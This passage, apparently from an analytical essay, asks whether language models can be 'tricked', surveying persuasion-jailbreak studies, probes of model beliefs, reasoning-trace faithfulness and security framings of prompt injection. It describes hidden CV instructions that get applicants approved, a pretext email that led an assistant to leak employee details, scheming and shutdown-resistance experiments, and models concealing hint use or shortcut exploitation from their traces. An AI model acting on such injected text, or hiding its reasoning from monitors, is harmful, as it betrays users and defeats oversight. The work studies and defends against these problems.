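They did not retest another part of the original study, which added irrelevant clauses to the problems. Other experiments suggest that such details cause errors, but that the effect depends heavily on the model. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used maths problems in Bangla, irrelevant details cut the accuracy of one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, from 53.7% to 13.0%. Quantities belonging to other people or things in the story reduced accuracy the most. Models trained to reason at length did much better. *BanglaMATH* (2025)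 tested two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and found that neither was reliable when problems included one to four irrelevant details. But in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models stayed accurate on a four-step deduction with 32 irrelevant rules added, and at least three made no mistakes with 128.

Schoolchildren make mistakes of this kind too. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reviews research on pupils who go straight from the numbers and keywords in a problem to a calculation without picturing the situation. A teacher who hears that a model "just grabbed the numbers" would have a fair idea of which problems to test it with.

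Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models by giving them short everyday scenarios and asking them to choose the likelier of two endings. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but both people and models often miss this. People were also better at working out directions from a city than from a painting, although the geometry is the same.

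Across the different kinds of scenario, the scores of one model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with the human scores. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because participants in a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when the same scenario came up again, and even defended them. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If so, critics who infer that a model isn't reasoning just because one irrelevant word changes its answer would have to say the same of people.

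The likeness is weaker in better models, however. GPT-5.2 chose the right ending 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and its answers followed the human pattern less closely. GPT-4 had also moved away from human performance on the Moses questions. Human mistakes may be a good guide to how models of middling ability fail, but not the strongest ones.

Długosz and colleagues cite research in which changing the capitalization of a prompt, or the separator between its parts, drastically changed the answers of both large and small models. A person would hardly notice a dash in place of a colon. The word "tricked" suggests that someone wrote something misleading, so an engineer who thinks only in those terms would have no reason to test punctuation.

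Models also do not reliably share the illusions that people have. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three kinds of sentence that sound acceptable to people but are faulty, and found that the models did not consistently show the same effect as people. But *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) gave people and models, including GPT-5.5, pairs of written scenarios based on illusions about time, and the models leaned in the same direction as people on average, and more strongly.

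A model doesn't sit through dull afternoons, so it is hard to see how it could share the experience behind an illusion about time. A simpler explanation is that it learned from text how people describe such afternoons, or what psychologists have written about them. The same explanation may apply when a model responds to social pressure.

### Persuasion and the word "parahuman"

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that familiar persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% for requests that models should refuse, across 126,000 conversations.

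They call this susceptibility "parahuman", meaning that models respond to social influence as people do, despite lacking subjective experience and understanding. They don't claim to know exactly why this happens, but they think training is the most plausible explanation. Human text contains countless exchanges in which a certain social cue comes before a certain response, and a model learns these patterns along with the language. Developers then reward cooperative answers, which may strengthen the effect.

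"Parahuman" is useful because it lets a reader predict the behaviour without assuming a mind behind it. But it combines a finding with the claims that models lack understanding and that they resemble people, and the experiment tested neither claim. A system that understood the requests could have produced the same compliance rates, and no people received the same prompts for comparison. To establish the likeness, researchers would need to include kinds of pressure that don't work on people. If those raised compliance just as much, the models would be easy to influence but not in a particularly human way.

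If the explanation from training text is correct, a model responds to pressure by imitating how people respond to it. On the role-play account of chatbots, this does not count as being persuaded, because the model only produces the sort of text that a persuaded person would write.

But people also learn from others how to respond to social pressure, and nobody concludes that they are only imitating persuasion. The origin of a response doesn't settle whether it is persuasion, so it is more useful to ask what the response depends on now. Someone who agrees to a request for a particular reason will usually change her mind when she learns that the reason was false. Researchers could correct the claims in the persuasive prompt and see whether compliance falls back to about 35%. They could also ask the model separately whether it should grant the request. If it still answers no but complies anyway,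 it has at most given in without being convinced. People do both, and "persuaded" can mean either giving in or being convinced.

Until someone runs such tests, "the user got the model to comply" is a safe description of an average effect, but it is less safe for a single conversation, because 35.3% of the control conversations also ended in compliance. If persuasion never prevents compliance, about 69% (35.3/51.3) of the successes with persuasion would have happened without it. Someone who posts one transcript and claims to have talked a model into something is therefore probably wrong, if these averages apply to the case.

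### What went wrong in the ape-language studies

Striking single cases misled researchers long before chatbots. In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase she had invented. But nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. Another psychologist, Herbert Terrace, systematically analysed recordings of sessions with his chimpanzee Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

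Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming has made similar mistakes. "Scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI system to have. The team, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, don't deny that scheming is possible. They ask other researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs as well as the best examples, include control conditions, state in advance what would count as evidence, and use words for mental states only when the evidence supports them.

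Some experimenters tell a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. When it sometimes continues the task, they report that it resists shutdown. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If its recommendations are also inconsistent, the original result may show only that models behave inconsistently when their instructions conflict.

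The experiments on trick questions meet several of these standards. The riddle study used matched pairs, and Meincke and colleagues compared each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. Fascendini and colleagues also announced their scoring rules in advance. They later loosened the rules because some riddles had other valid answers, but they published both sets of results, and the main finding was the same. The three large 2026 studies on riddles, false claims and persuasion all used a language model to score the answers, which could introduce errors. In each study, people also scored a sample of the answers and mostly agreed with the model's scores.

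The experiments are weaker at stating what would count as evidence for a mental word. Summerfield and colleagues say that "deception" requires the deceiver to pass on false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. To show that a model was "tricked" in the narrow sense, a researcher would similarly have to show that the misleading input changed what the model took to be true, not just its output. Meincke and colleagues measured only compliance. Hagendorff and colleagues' check on the location of the church is a step towards such a test, and it suggests that trick questions change only the output.

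The same standards apply to those who deny that models have minds. Experiments that changed the numbers in maths problems seemed to show that models can't reason, until Długosz and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation. Critics who say that a mistake proves a model is "only matching patterns" need to compare the model with people given the same task, just as the ape researchers needed to compare their results with chance.

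### Replies to the demand for stricter evidence

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is what matters. They answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. She may have cheated or made a mistake, and we can't tell which from one call. This is right about motives, but an engineer often wants to know whether a system has a weakness. Suppose a hidden sentence in a CV gets one unqualified applicant approved, and removing it reverses the decision each time the engineer reruns the CV. She has found a weakness and should fix it. She needs more cases only to learn how common the weakness is and why the sentence works.

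Another reply is that models improve so quickly that a careful study may be out of date when it appears. Summerfield and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between speed and care, and that early, rougher reports are sometimes justified. The results on trick questions support both sides. GPT-3's tendency to accept false premises had mostly disappeared in GPT-4, which is a reason to publish quickly. But researchers had to check what the models knew to show that this was a weakness for trick questions and not ignorance.

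Summerfield and colleagues hold that if a model's apparent scheming is only instruction-following, "scheming" is the wrong word. Some researchers may object that a model can do both at once. For scheming, that depends on whether the goal was the model's own. The objection is much stronger for "tricked". A clerk who pays an invoice because of a memo forged in her boss's name has followed an instruction, and the forger has tricked her. In the same way, the recruiter's model followed an instruction, and the applicant exploited that. "It was only following instructions" therefore counts against "tricked" in the narrow sense, but not in the broad sense.

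The recruiter's firm could test its own system in the same way. It would give the same CVs to the model and to a group of human screeners, with the hidden sentence made visible to the screeners. Some copies would contain invented experience, some an instruction to approve, and some only a change of punctuation. Unaltered copies would serve as controls. If invented experience raises approvals by a similar amount for the model and the screeners, the firm can use what it knows about how people are deceived to look for other false claims that would mislead the model. If the instruction or the punctuation affects only the model, the firm will have to find such weaknesses by testing the software.

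## Evidence from inside models and from their written reasoning

A trick question can change a model's output without changing what the model represents as true. To distinguish these two effects, researchers study the numbers a model computes as it processes text and the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that receives only these numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains how researchers build a probe for truth. They run a model on statements they labelled true or false, record its activity at the last token of each, and train the classifier to predict the labels from those records. They then apply it to new statements.

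The example below uses invented numbers and pretends that the list has two entries instead of thousands.

| Statement | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Iron is a metal (true) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Iron is a gas (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lima is in Peru (new) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Neither entry is enough on its own, because a true and a false statement share the value 2 in one column and the value 1 in the other. One simple kind of probe compares averages. The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 0), so the true average is higher by the same amount in both entries. The probe therefore adds the entries and classifies a statement as true if the sum is above 3, which is halfway between the two groups. The new statement scores 4, so the probe correctly classifies it as true, even though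 "Peru" appeared only in a false statement during training.

Researchers have to make sure that a probe can't succeed just by spotting a word. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B each question with both answers and recorded its activity at the word "yes" or "no", which also captured how the model represents answers it would not have produced itself. They trained the probe on 90% of the questions, and it cleanly separated right from wrong answers on the rest.

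### What a successful probe leaves open

If a probe passes this test, the model's activity carries information about which statements are true. But the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with truth, and the model may not use the information.

Lampinen and colleagues showed that a probe meant to detect truth can easily detect something else. They told Gemma that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of each real answer. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as instructed, but a probe they had trained on ordinary prompts now classified the false answers as true. The probe had probably learned to detect which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one because developers train models to answer correctly.

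The recruiter's engineer could make the same mistake. If she trained a probe for "this candidate is qualified" on ordinary CVs, it might return "true" after a hidden instruction only because the instruction had made "approve" the expected answer. To avoid this problem, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to rely on something that stayed the same when the required answer changed.

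A probe meant to detect truth can also detect plausible wording instead. "Five years as a site engineer", for example, is plausible on a CV whether or not it is true. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes trained on text that states no facts and differs only in whether a token is likely to come next, then applied to true and false statements. An engineer could use such a probe as a control. If it sorts the statements about as well as her truth probe does, the truth probe may be detecting only plausibility.

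One task in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is to predict which of two conflicting beliefs will dominate in a model. Probes that received only the model's stored entries for the names involved, without the surrounding text, did at least as well as the model itself, probably by picking up on something as simple as how common each name is. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and denies that researchers are probing concepts at all. It links a probe's score to the answer that goes with an internal state.

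However, there is reason to expect a text predictor to separate truth from falsehood. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that can distinguish the two will therefore better predict what follows. They trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which then improved its predictions.

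This gives people who think models have beliefs stronger evidence than a correlation, because the internal difference exists for a purpose. It also suggests a way to mislead a model. If a model tracks, among other things, whether a passage is reliable, it might register one invented job in an otherwise accurate CV as true because the lines around it are accurate. An engineer could test this by moving the same invented job into a CV full of obvious falsehoods.

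Probes can also reflect a model's errors. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports tests of models that researchers had trained to accept invented facts. The researchers counted how often a probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, and found that the models represented the implanted facts much as they represented true statements. A probe for belief should behave this way, because people's false beliefs also seem true to them. But the researchers implanted these falsehoods through training, while the applicant has only one prompt to work with.

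Even a probe that tracks the right thing may have found information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), as in representationalist theories of belief, an internal state counts as a representation only if it helps to drive behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activity along the direction that the probe uses. If raising the "has worked as a site engineer" score makes approval more likely, the state plays a part in the decision. Lampinen and colleagues tried related interventions and found that, in some conversations, the same change had opposite effects on the output early on and later.

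*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that a state can affect a model's output even when the model can't access that state to report it. So if the recruiter asks why the system approved the applicant, its answer is not a reading of the internal state, and she would need to check it against the probe.

### Whether a model's answers and decisions agree

Researchers can also look for belief by asking a model many related questions and checking whether a single belief would explain all the answers. Interpretivists ask for this kind of evidence. Earlier studies found models that described an event as likely and then acted as if it weren't.

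In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models in three fields. In one, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each field had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about each case in separate runs.

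Three of the questions asked how probable the event was. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these specified the stakes in one of three ways. For example, the prompt might include an instruction to say yes if the probability was above 20%, a bet that won four points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't, or a statement that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. All three should produce the same decision. If *r* is the number of points won, or how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, saying yes is worthwhile when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). Here *r* is 4, so the threshold is 1/5.

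Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. In a simple version of their formula, the odds of *z* are divided by the odds of the threshold, and the result is raised to a power *b* to give the odds of a yes. The power *b* measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes. Suppose *z* is 0.25 and *b* is 4. With a threshold of 20%, the odds of a yes are ((1/3)/(1/4))<sup>4</sup>, or about 3.2 to 1, so the model says yes about 76% of the time. With a threshold of 33% and the same *z*, it says yes only about 16% of the time.

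They estimated the hidden number *z* for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

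Weaker models were less consistent. They often answered yes only at a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet, although the stakes were the same. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined for it.

A fixed scoring program would also pass this test. If it computed a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared it with the threshold in each question, one number would be behind all its answers. But somebody would have to write one program for kidney disease and another for Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the fields and two of the three ways of describing the stakes, then used it to predict decisions in the remaining field with the remaining description. The predictions were still accurate for the best models. The belief description thus let them predict behaviour in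 situations they hadn't fitted it to, which is what the intentional stance is supposed to make possible.

They leave open whether *z* is really a belief, and say a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it is one. Their cases are also single decisions about yes-or-no facts, so they suit the recruiter's system but not an agent that works for hours. Of the three fields, Werewolf is the closest to the dispute over tricking, because a werewolf who persuades other players of her innocence has tricked them in the narrow sense. Researchers could use the same method to measure how much a particular lie lowers *z* for the player who told it.

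### A false belief or a part to play

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a problem for all these methods in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They wanted examples of models deceiving people to test a detector, but labelling an output as a lie requires knowing what the model believed at the time. Researchers usually find this out in one conversation and assume that the model still believes it in another. But a prompt can change the belief or lead the model to play a part, and in either case the output may look the same as a lie.

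Their examples come from tests that Google DeepMind researchers ran on Google's models. One prompt, from a benchmark called MASK, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The benchmark counts this reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real. When they said it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, the model nearly always identified itself as Google's again.

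Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. This time it was very hard to get the model to drop the claim, although strong contrary evidence could work. Neither a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen nor prompts assigning it more implausible characters had the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement probably changed what the model believed about its own identity. If so, the model was misinformed rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

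Results from Lampinen and colleagues make it harder to settle such cases with a probe, a method that relies on an actor's beliefs staying the same while he speaks his lines. They replayed a conversation to Gemma in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, Gemma's accuracy on questions about the conversation's subject fell from 77.8% to zero, and the improved probe, which had still worked on opposite day, now classified the wrong answers as true. Its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

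The model's internal activity changed along with its output, as it would if the conversation had changed the model's beliefs. But Lampinen and colleagues also gave Gemma a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched with each speaker. People don't usually change their minds that often, so Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model's activity fits whatever role it is currently playing. Shanahan, who developed the role-play account of chatbots, is a co-author.

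Fiction had much less effect when the prompt presented it as fiction. The probe's readings barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker changes than the largest version, and the 4-billion version showed little change. These results come from a small number of conversations, and because the researchers recorded activity after the answer was in the prompt, they could not check whether that activity would have caused the answer.

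Role-play is a reasonable explanation for the argument between two copies, but that doesn't make every internal change role-play, because a model that reads convincing evidence should also change what it represents as true. The two must differ in what else changes and what would reverse the change. A belief about the applicant should respond to evidence about him, such as a letter from the employer he named, whereas role-play should respond to the model being told that the scene is over.

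In the recruiter's case, a hidden instruction looks more like a cue to play a role than like evidence, because it tells the model what to output without giving a reason to think well of the applicant. Invented experience does give such a reason and doesn't dictate the output, so it looks more like evidence. The engineer could follow each approval with a message that ends the screening task and asks, for a separate record, how many years the applicant has worked as a site engineer. If the model still answers "five", the invented job affected more than the screening role.

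Asking a model what it believed isn't conclusive, because it may keep playing a part when questioned. Smith and colleagues note that with people and animals, we can compare what they say with what they do. A chat model's only actions are its words. In the recruiter's system, "approve" both makes a statement about the candidate and puts him on the interview list, so the list isn't independent evidence of what the model believed. If an agent could also phone the previous employer, whether it made the call would tell us more.

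### Calling the written steps "thinking"

Many newer models write a reasoning trace before their final answer, and their makers often present this trace as the model's thinking. If it is, reading it would be the easiest way to find out whether someone misled the model.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that "reasoning" is the wrong name for the steps a model writes before its answer, and that the name does harm. When developers reward answers that a program can check, they don't check whether the steps are correct or whether the answer follows from them. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the steps improve accuracy, but deny that this makes the steps an account of how the model reached its answer.

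Their main evidence comes from models they trained to solve mazes by first writing out the moves of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check every step. Valid steps were only loosely associated with a correct final path. They then trained other models on swapped steps, pairing each maze with the search for a different maze. Accuracy was high when the training steps were all correct or all swapped, and fell only when the two were mixed. They suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the steps, even if the steps mean nothing.

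Similarly, when they trained existing models to answer questions, those trained on incorrect steps and correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps. The length of a trace isn't a reliable sign of effort either. When the start and goal were in open space with no walls between them, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces and still failed.

These experiments show that a model trained on meaningless steps can benefit from them, but a model trained on meaningful steps may still use their meaning. The maze models were also trained on a single narrow task. Kambhampati and colleagues also go too far about the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes wrote in the middle of a problem. They say it can't mark a sudden change in the model's internal state, because the model has no such state and the only new thing afterwards is one more token. But a model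 computes new internal activity for every token, and Lampinen and colleagues measured large changes in that activity. A probe could test whether an "aha" accompanies such a change.

Their case against the word is stronger when it concerns readers. In an experiment, people who couldn't check the answers themselves trusted an answer more, whether it was right or wrong, when they also saw the trace or a summary of it. They were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want developers to stop making traces look more human and users to rely on checks of the answer itself.

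### Hints that models use but do not mention

A trace could be meaningful and still leave out something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they look for the hint in the trace. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues did this with reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them.

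The same source describes a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that combines hints with probes. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted whether it would use the hint, and did so as well as a second language model that had read the whole trace. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than the second model. The first model's internal activity thus contained information about the hint's influence that a reader of the trace couldn't recover.

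Other results are more favourable to traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful about hints than models without reasoning training. The comparison used one multiple-choice test and only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. *Lie to Me* also warns that a trace can be faithful in what it includes and still omit a key factor, and that model families differ sharply in this.

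Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised the written reasoning. The run made words about exploiting shortcuts 61% rarer, while signs that the model was exploiting them became 26% more common.

In the recruiter's case, a trace that never mentions the hidden sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence had no effect. A trace that mentions it is more useful because it may give the engineer a specific false claim to investigate, such as "the recruiter has asked for this candidate to be approved", though she still has to check whether that claim affected the output.

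### Evidence that the written steps affect the answer

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers. For each of 30 cases in each field, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning without giving a number, then asked it for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to a case. If the reasoning had no influence, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones. The result held for both models they tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

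This rules out the idea that the answer is already settled and the text has no effect on it. It doesn't refute Kambhampati and colleagues, who agree that the steps change the probabilities of later tokens but deny that they work through their meaning. They compare the steps to additions to the prompt that happen to help. Researchers can test this by editing a trace before the model finishes. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models that cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a paraphrase but changes after a mistake in the way the mistake implies, the model is using the meaning of the steps and not just their wording. The results depend on the model, the task and how the reasoning is organised, so they don't support one conclusion about all traces.

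Hard tasks give the best reason to take traces seriously. Smith and colleagues point out that models in 2025 struggled to carry out complicated plans, including deceptive ones, unless they wrote the plan down. If a model needs a written step to succeed, that step helps produce the result, much as a pupil's written working does in long division. Smith and colleagues expect this to hold less well as models become able to do more without writing.

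"Thinking" is thus a fair word for the trace if it means steps that help produce an answer, at least where editing them changes the answer appropriately. But the word is misleading if readers take it to mean a complete and accurate record of why the model answered as it did. People's explanations of their own choices aren't reliable records either, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, but someone reading a model's "thoughts" may think she is seeing the process itself rather than another output.

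### Misled or redirected

A model was misled if the added text changed its output by giving it a false belief, and redirected if the text changed its output without giving it one. The engineer could look for this difference by using these methods together on the weak points of her own system. The invented numbers below show what she might find.

| Measurement | Nothing added | Invented experience | Hidden instruction |
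|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "approve" | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model's stated probability that the applicant is qualified | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Bet that wins two points if he is qualified and loses one if not | Declined | Accepted | Declined |
| Probe for "He has worked as a site engineer" | False | False before the claim, true after it | False |

With the invented experience, all the measures change together, as they would if a single belief had changed. The engineer should then check that the change lasts after the screening task ends and that a letter from the supposed employer reverses it. She should also artificially lower the probe's score and see whether approval becomes less likely. If all of this holds, she has about as much evidence as anyone could reasonably ask for that the claim misled the model, without having settled what belief is.

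The hidden instruction changes only the approval. The model's other outputs still treat the applicant as unqualified, so the instruction redirected the model without misleading it about him. A cleverer applicant could hide this pattern by writing "describe this candidate as highly qualified", which would also raise the stated probability. The probe would then be the most important evidence, and the engineer would have to train it on CVs in which the instructions and the facts conflict. Otherwise, it might fail as the first probe did on opposite day.

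The hidden instruction may still have misled the model about who wrote it. Labelling the sentence as the applicant's shows only whether the approval depends on who wrote it. To find out who the model took the author to be, the engineer could train another probe on sentences by the recruiter and by applicants. If the probe classifies the instruction as the recruiter's, and the label corrects both that classification and the approval, the applicant misled the model about whose instruction it was. If the probe classifies it as the applicant's and the system still approves him, he only redirected the system.

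## How security engineers describe prompt injection

The defence that the recruiter's engineer tries first against the next hidden sentence will depend on how she describes the last one. Security engineers have described prompt injection as commands slipped into data, as the misuse of a program's privileges, and as a con. Some of these descriptions make the model sound much more human than others, so comparing the defences they lead to is a practical way to test whether the words matter.

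### A name borrowed from databases

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction inside it. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the recruiter's firm keeps its applicants in a database, and its website builds each search command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a name, then punctuation that marks the end of the name, then a second command that deletes the records, and the database runs both commands. Programmers prevent this by sending the command with a blank where the name belongs and sending the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. David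 C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

Willison hoped for a similar fix, in which a model would take its instruction and its data as separate inputs. One OpenAI model already did this, but an instruction in the data could still override the intended one. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that separating the inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing kind of model.

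*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A program can use SQL's formal grammar to work out which part of a query is a command, but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

The name "prompt injection" still helps engineers predict where attacks can happen. Wherever software joins an outsider's text to its own instruction, the outsider may be able to take control. The name is less useful for predicting what the text will contain. An engineer who searches only for hidden commands will miss an attack that uses an invented job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. Even if an agent ignores every outside instruction, false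 data can end up in the details of its actions, such as the account number in a payment.

Human words remained in use alongside the term "prompt injection". In the post that introduced the term, Willison wrote that GPT-3 translates well "provided you don't try to trick it".

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection "dangerous". He noticed that experienced web engineers assumed the two problems were alike, and he fears they will expect an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Engineers can train a model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or mark outside text as data. In his view, these methods try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, so they can make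 attacks harder but may never stop them. He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

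The customer had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did. As Hardy puts it, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep their authority separate. This is what makes the deputy "confused". The customer told it nothing false, and it need not have mistaken the billing file for something else. Hardy also writes that the compiler "intends" to use one authority for the statistics and the other for the debugging information, but few readers probably took him to mean that it had a mind.

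Tymshare first let the compiler state which authority it was using, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he couldn't give it one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

The recruiter's system resembles the compiler because it can put people on the interview list, which applicants can't do, and the hidden sentence gets it to use that power for an applicant. Tymshare could rewrite the compiler so that each action used the right authority, but a language model computes its output from the whole prompt at once, and no step records whose authority is behind the word "approve". David C therefore thinks engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but not this one.

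He recommends limiting the damage instead, with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. One rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If strangers can't use a firm's payment system, a model reading strangers' emails shouldn't be able to use it either.

Under this rule, the system would have no power over the interview list while it reads a CV, because the applicant has none. It could summarise the CV for the recruiter, but it couldn't do the job the firm bought it for. Thinking of the model as a deputy helps an engineer find powers the system doesn't need, but it is less helpful when the job requires the power.

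### The agency's own human words

Although David C denies that a model understands text as a person does, he writes that attackers can "coerce" it into using its tools and that a reworded attack may "confuse" it. He puts only "confuse" in quotation marks, though "coerce" is the stranger word to use here. To coerce a person is to force them with threats or pressure, and the hidden sentence in the CV contains neither.

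In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (August 2023), he had suggested testing models with "social engineering-like approaches" to "convince" them to disregard their instructions. Social engineering means getting into a system by misleading the people who work with it. The agency also co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with Australian, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. That guidance uses "confused deputy" in its technical sense, but warns of emails that "convince" agents to download malware and techniques that "trick" them. It also compares a compromised agent to an insider threat.

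In each case the word means roughly "get the system to", and the surrounding advice is about permissions, logs and approvals, which don't depend on the model having beliefs. Using the word this way isn't hypocritical, but it shows how hard the human words are to avoid, even for specialists who have just explained why a model isn't like a person.

### OpenAI's customer-service worker

OpenAI deliberately describes prompt injection in human terms. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), written for OpenAI by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, gives the argument for this description. Early attacks could be as crude as a command added to a Wikipedia page. As models became less likely to follow bare commands, attackers began to supply a pretext. In 2025,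 outside researchers reported an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and assured the assistant that it was authorised to send out an employee's details. The attack worked half the time in testing.

Many companies recommend a filter that sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary messages. Shadwell and Spânu reply that such filters rarely catch a developed pretext, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to judge it.

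Security engineers compare an AI agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker intends to act for the employer but spends all day talking to strangers, some of whom lie about a missing payment or make threats. A sensible employer trains the worker but still expects some lies to succeed, so the employer also has the software cap refunds and flag suspicious messages.

OpenAI looks for a source together with a sink. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to another site. A safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to transmit something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

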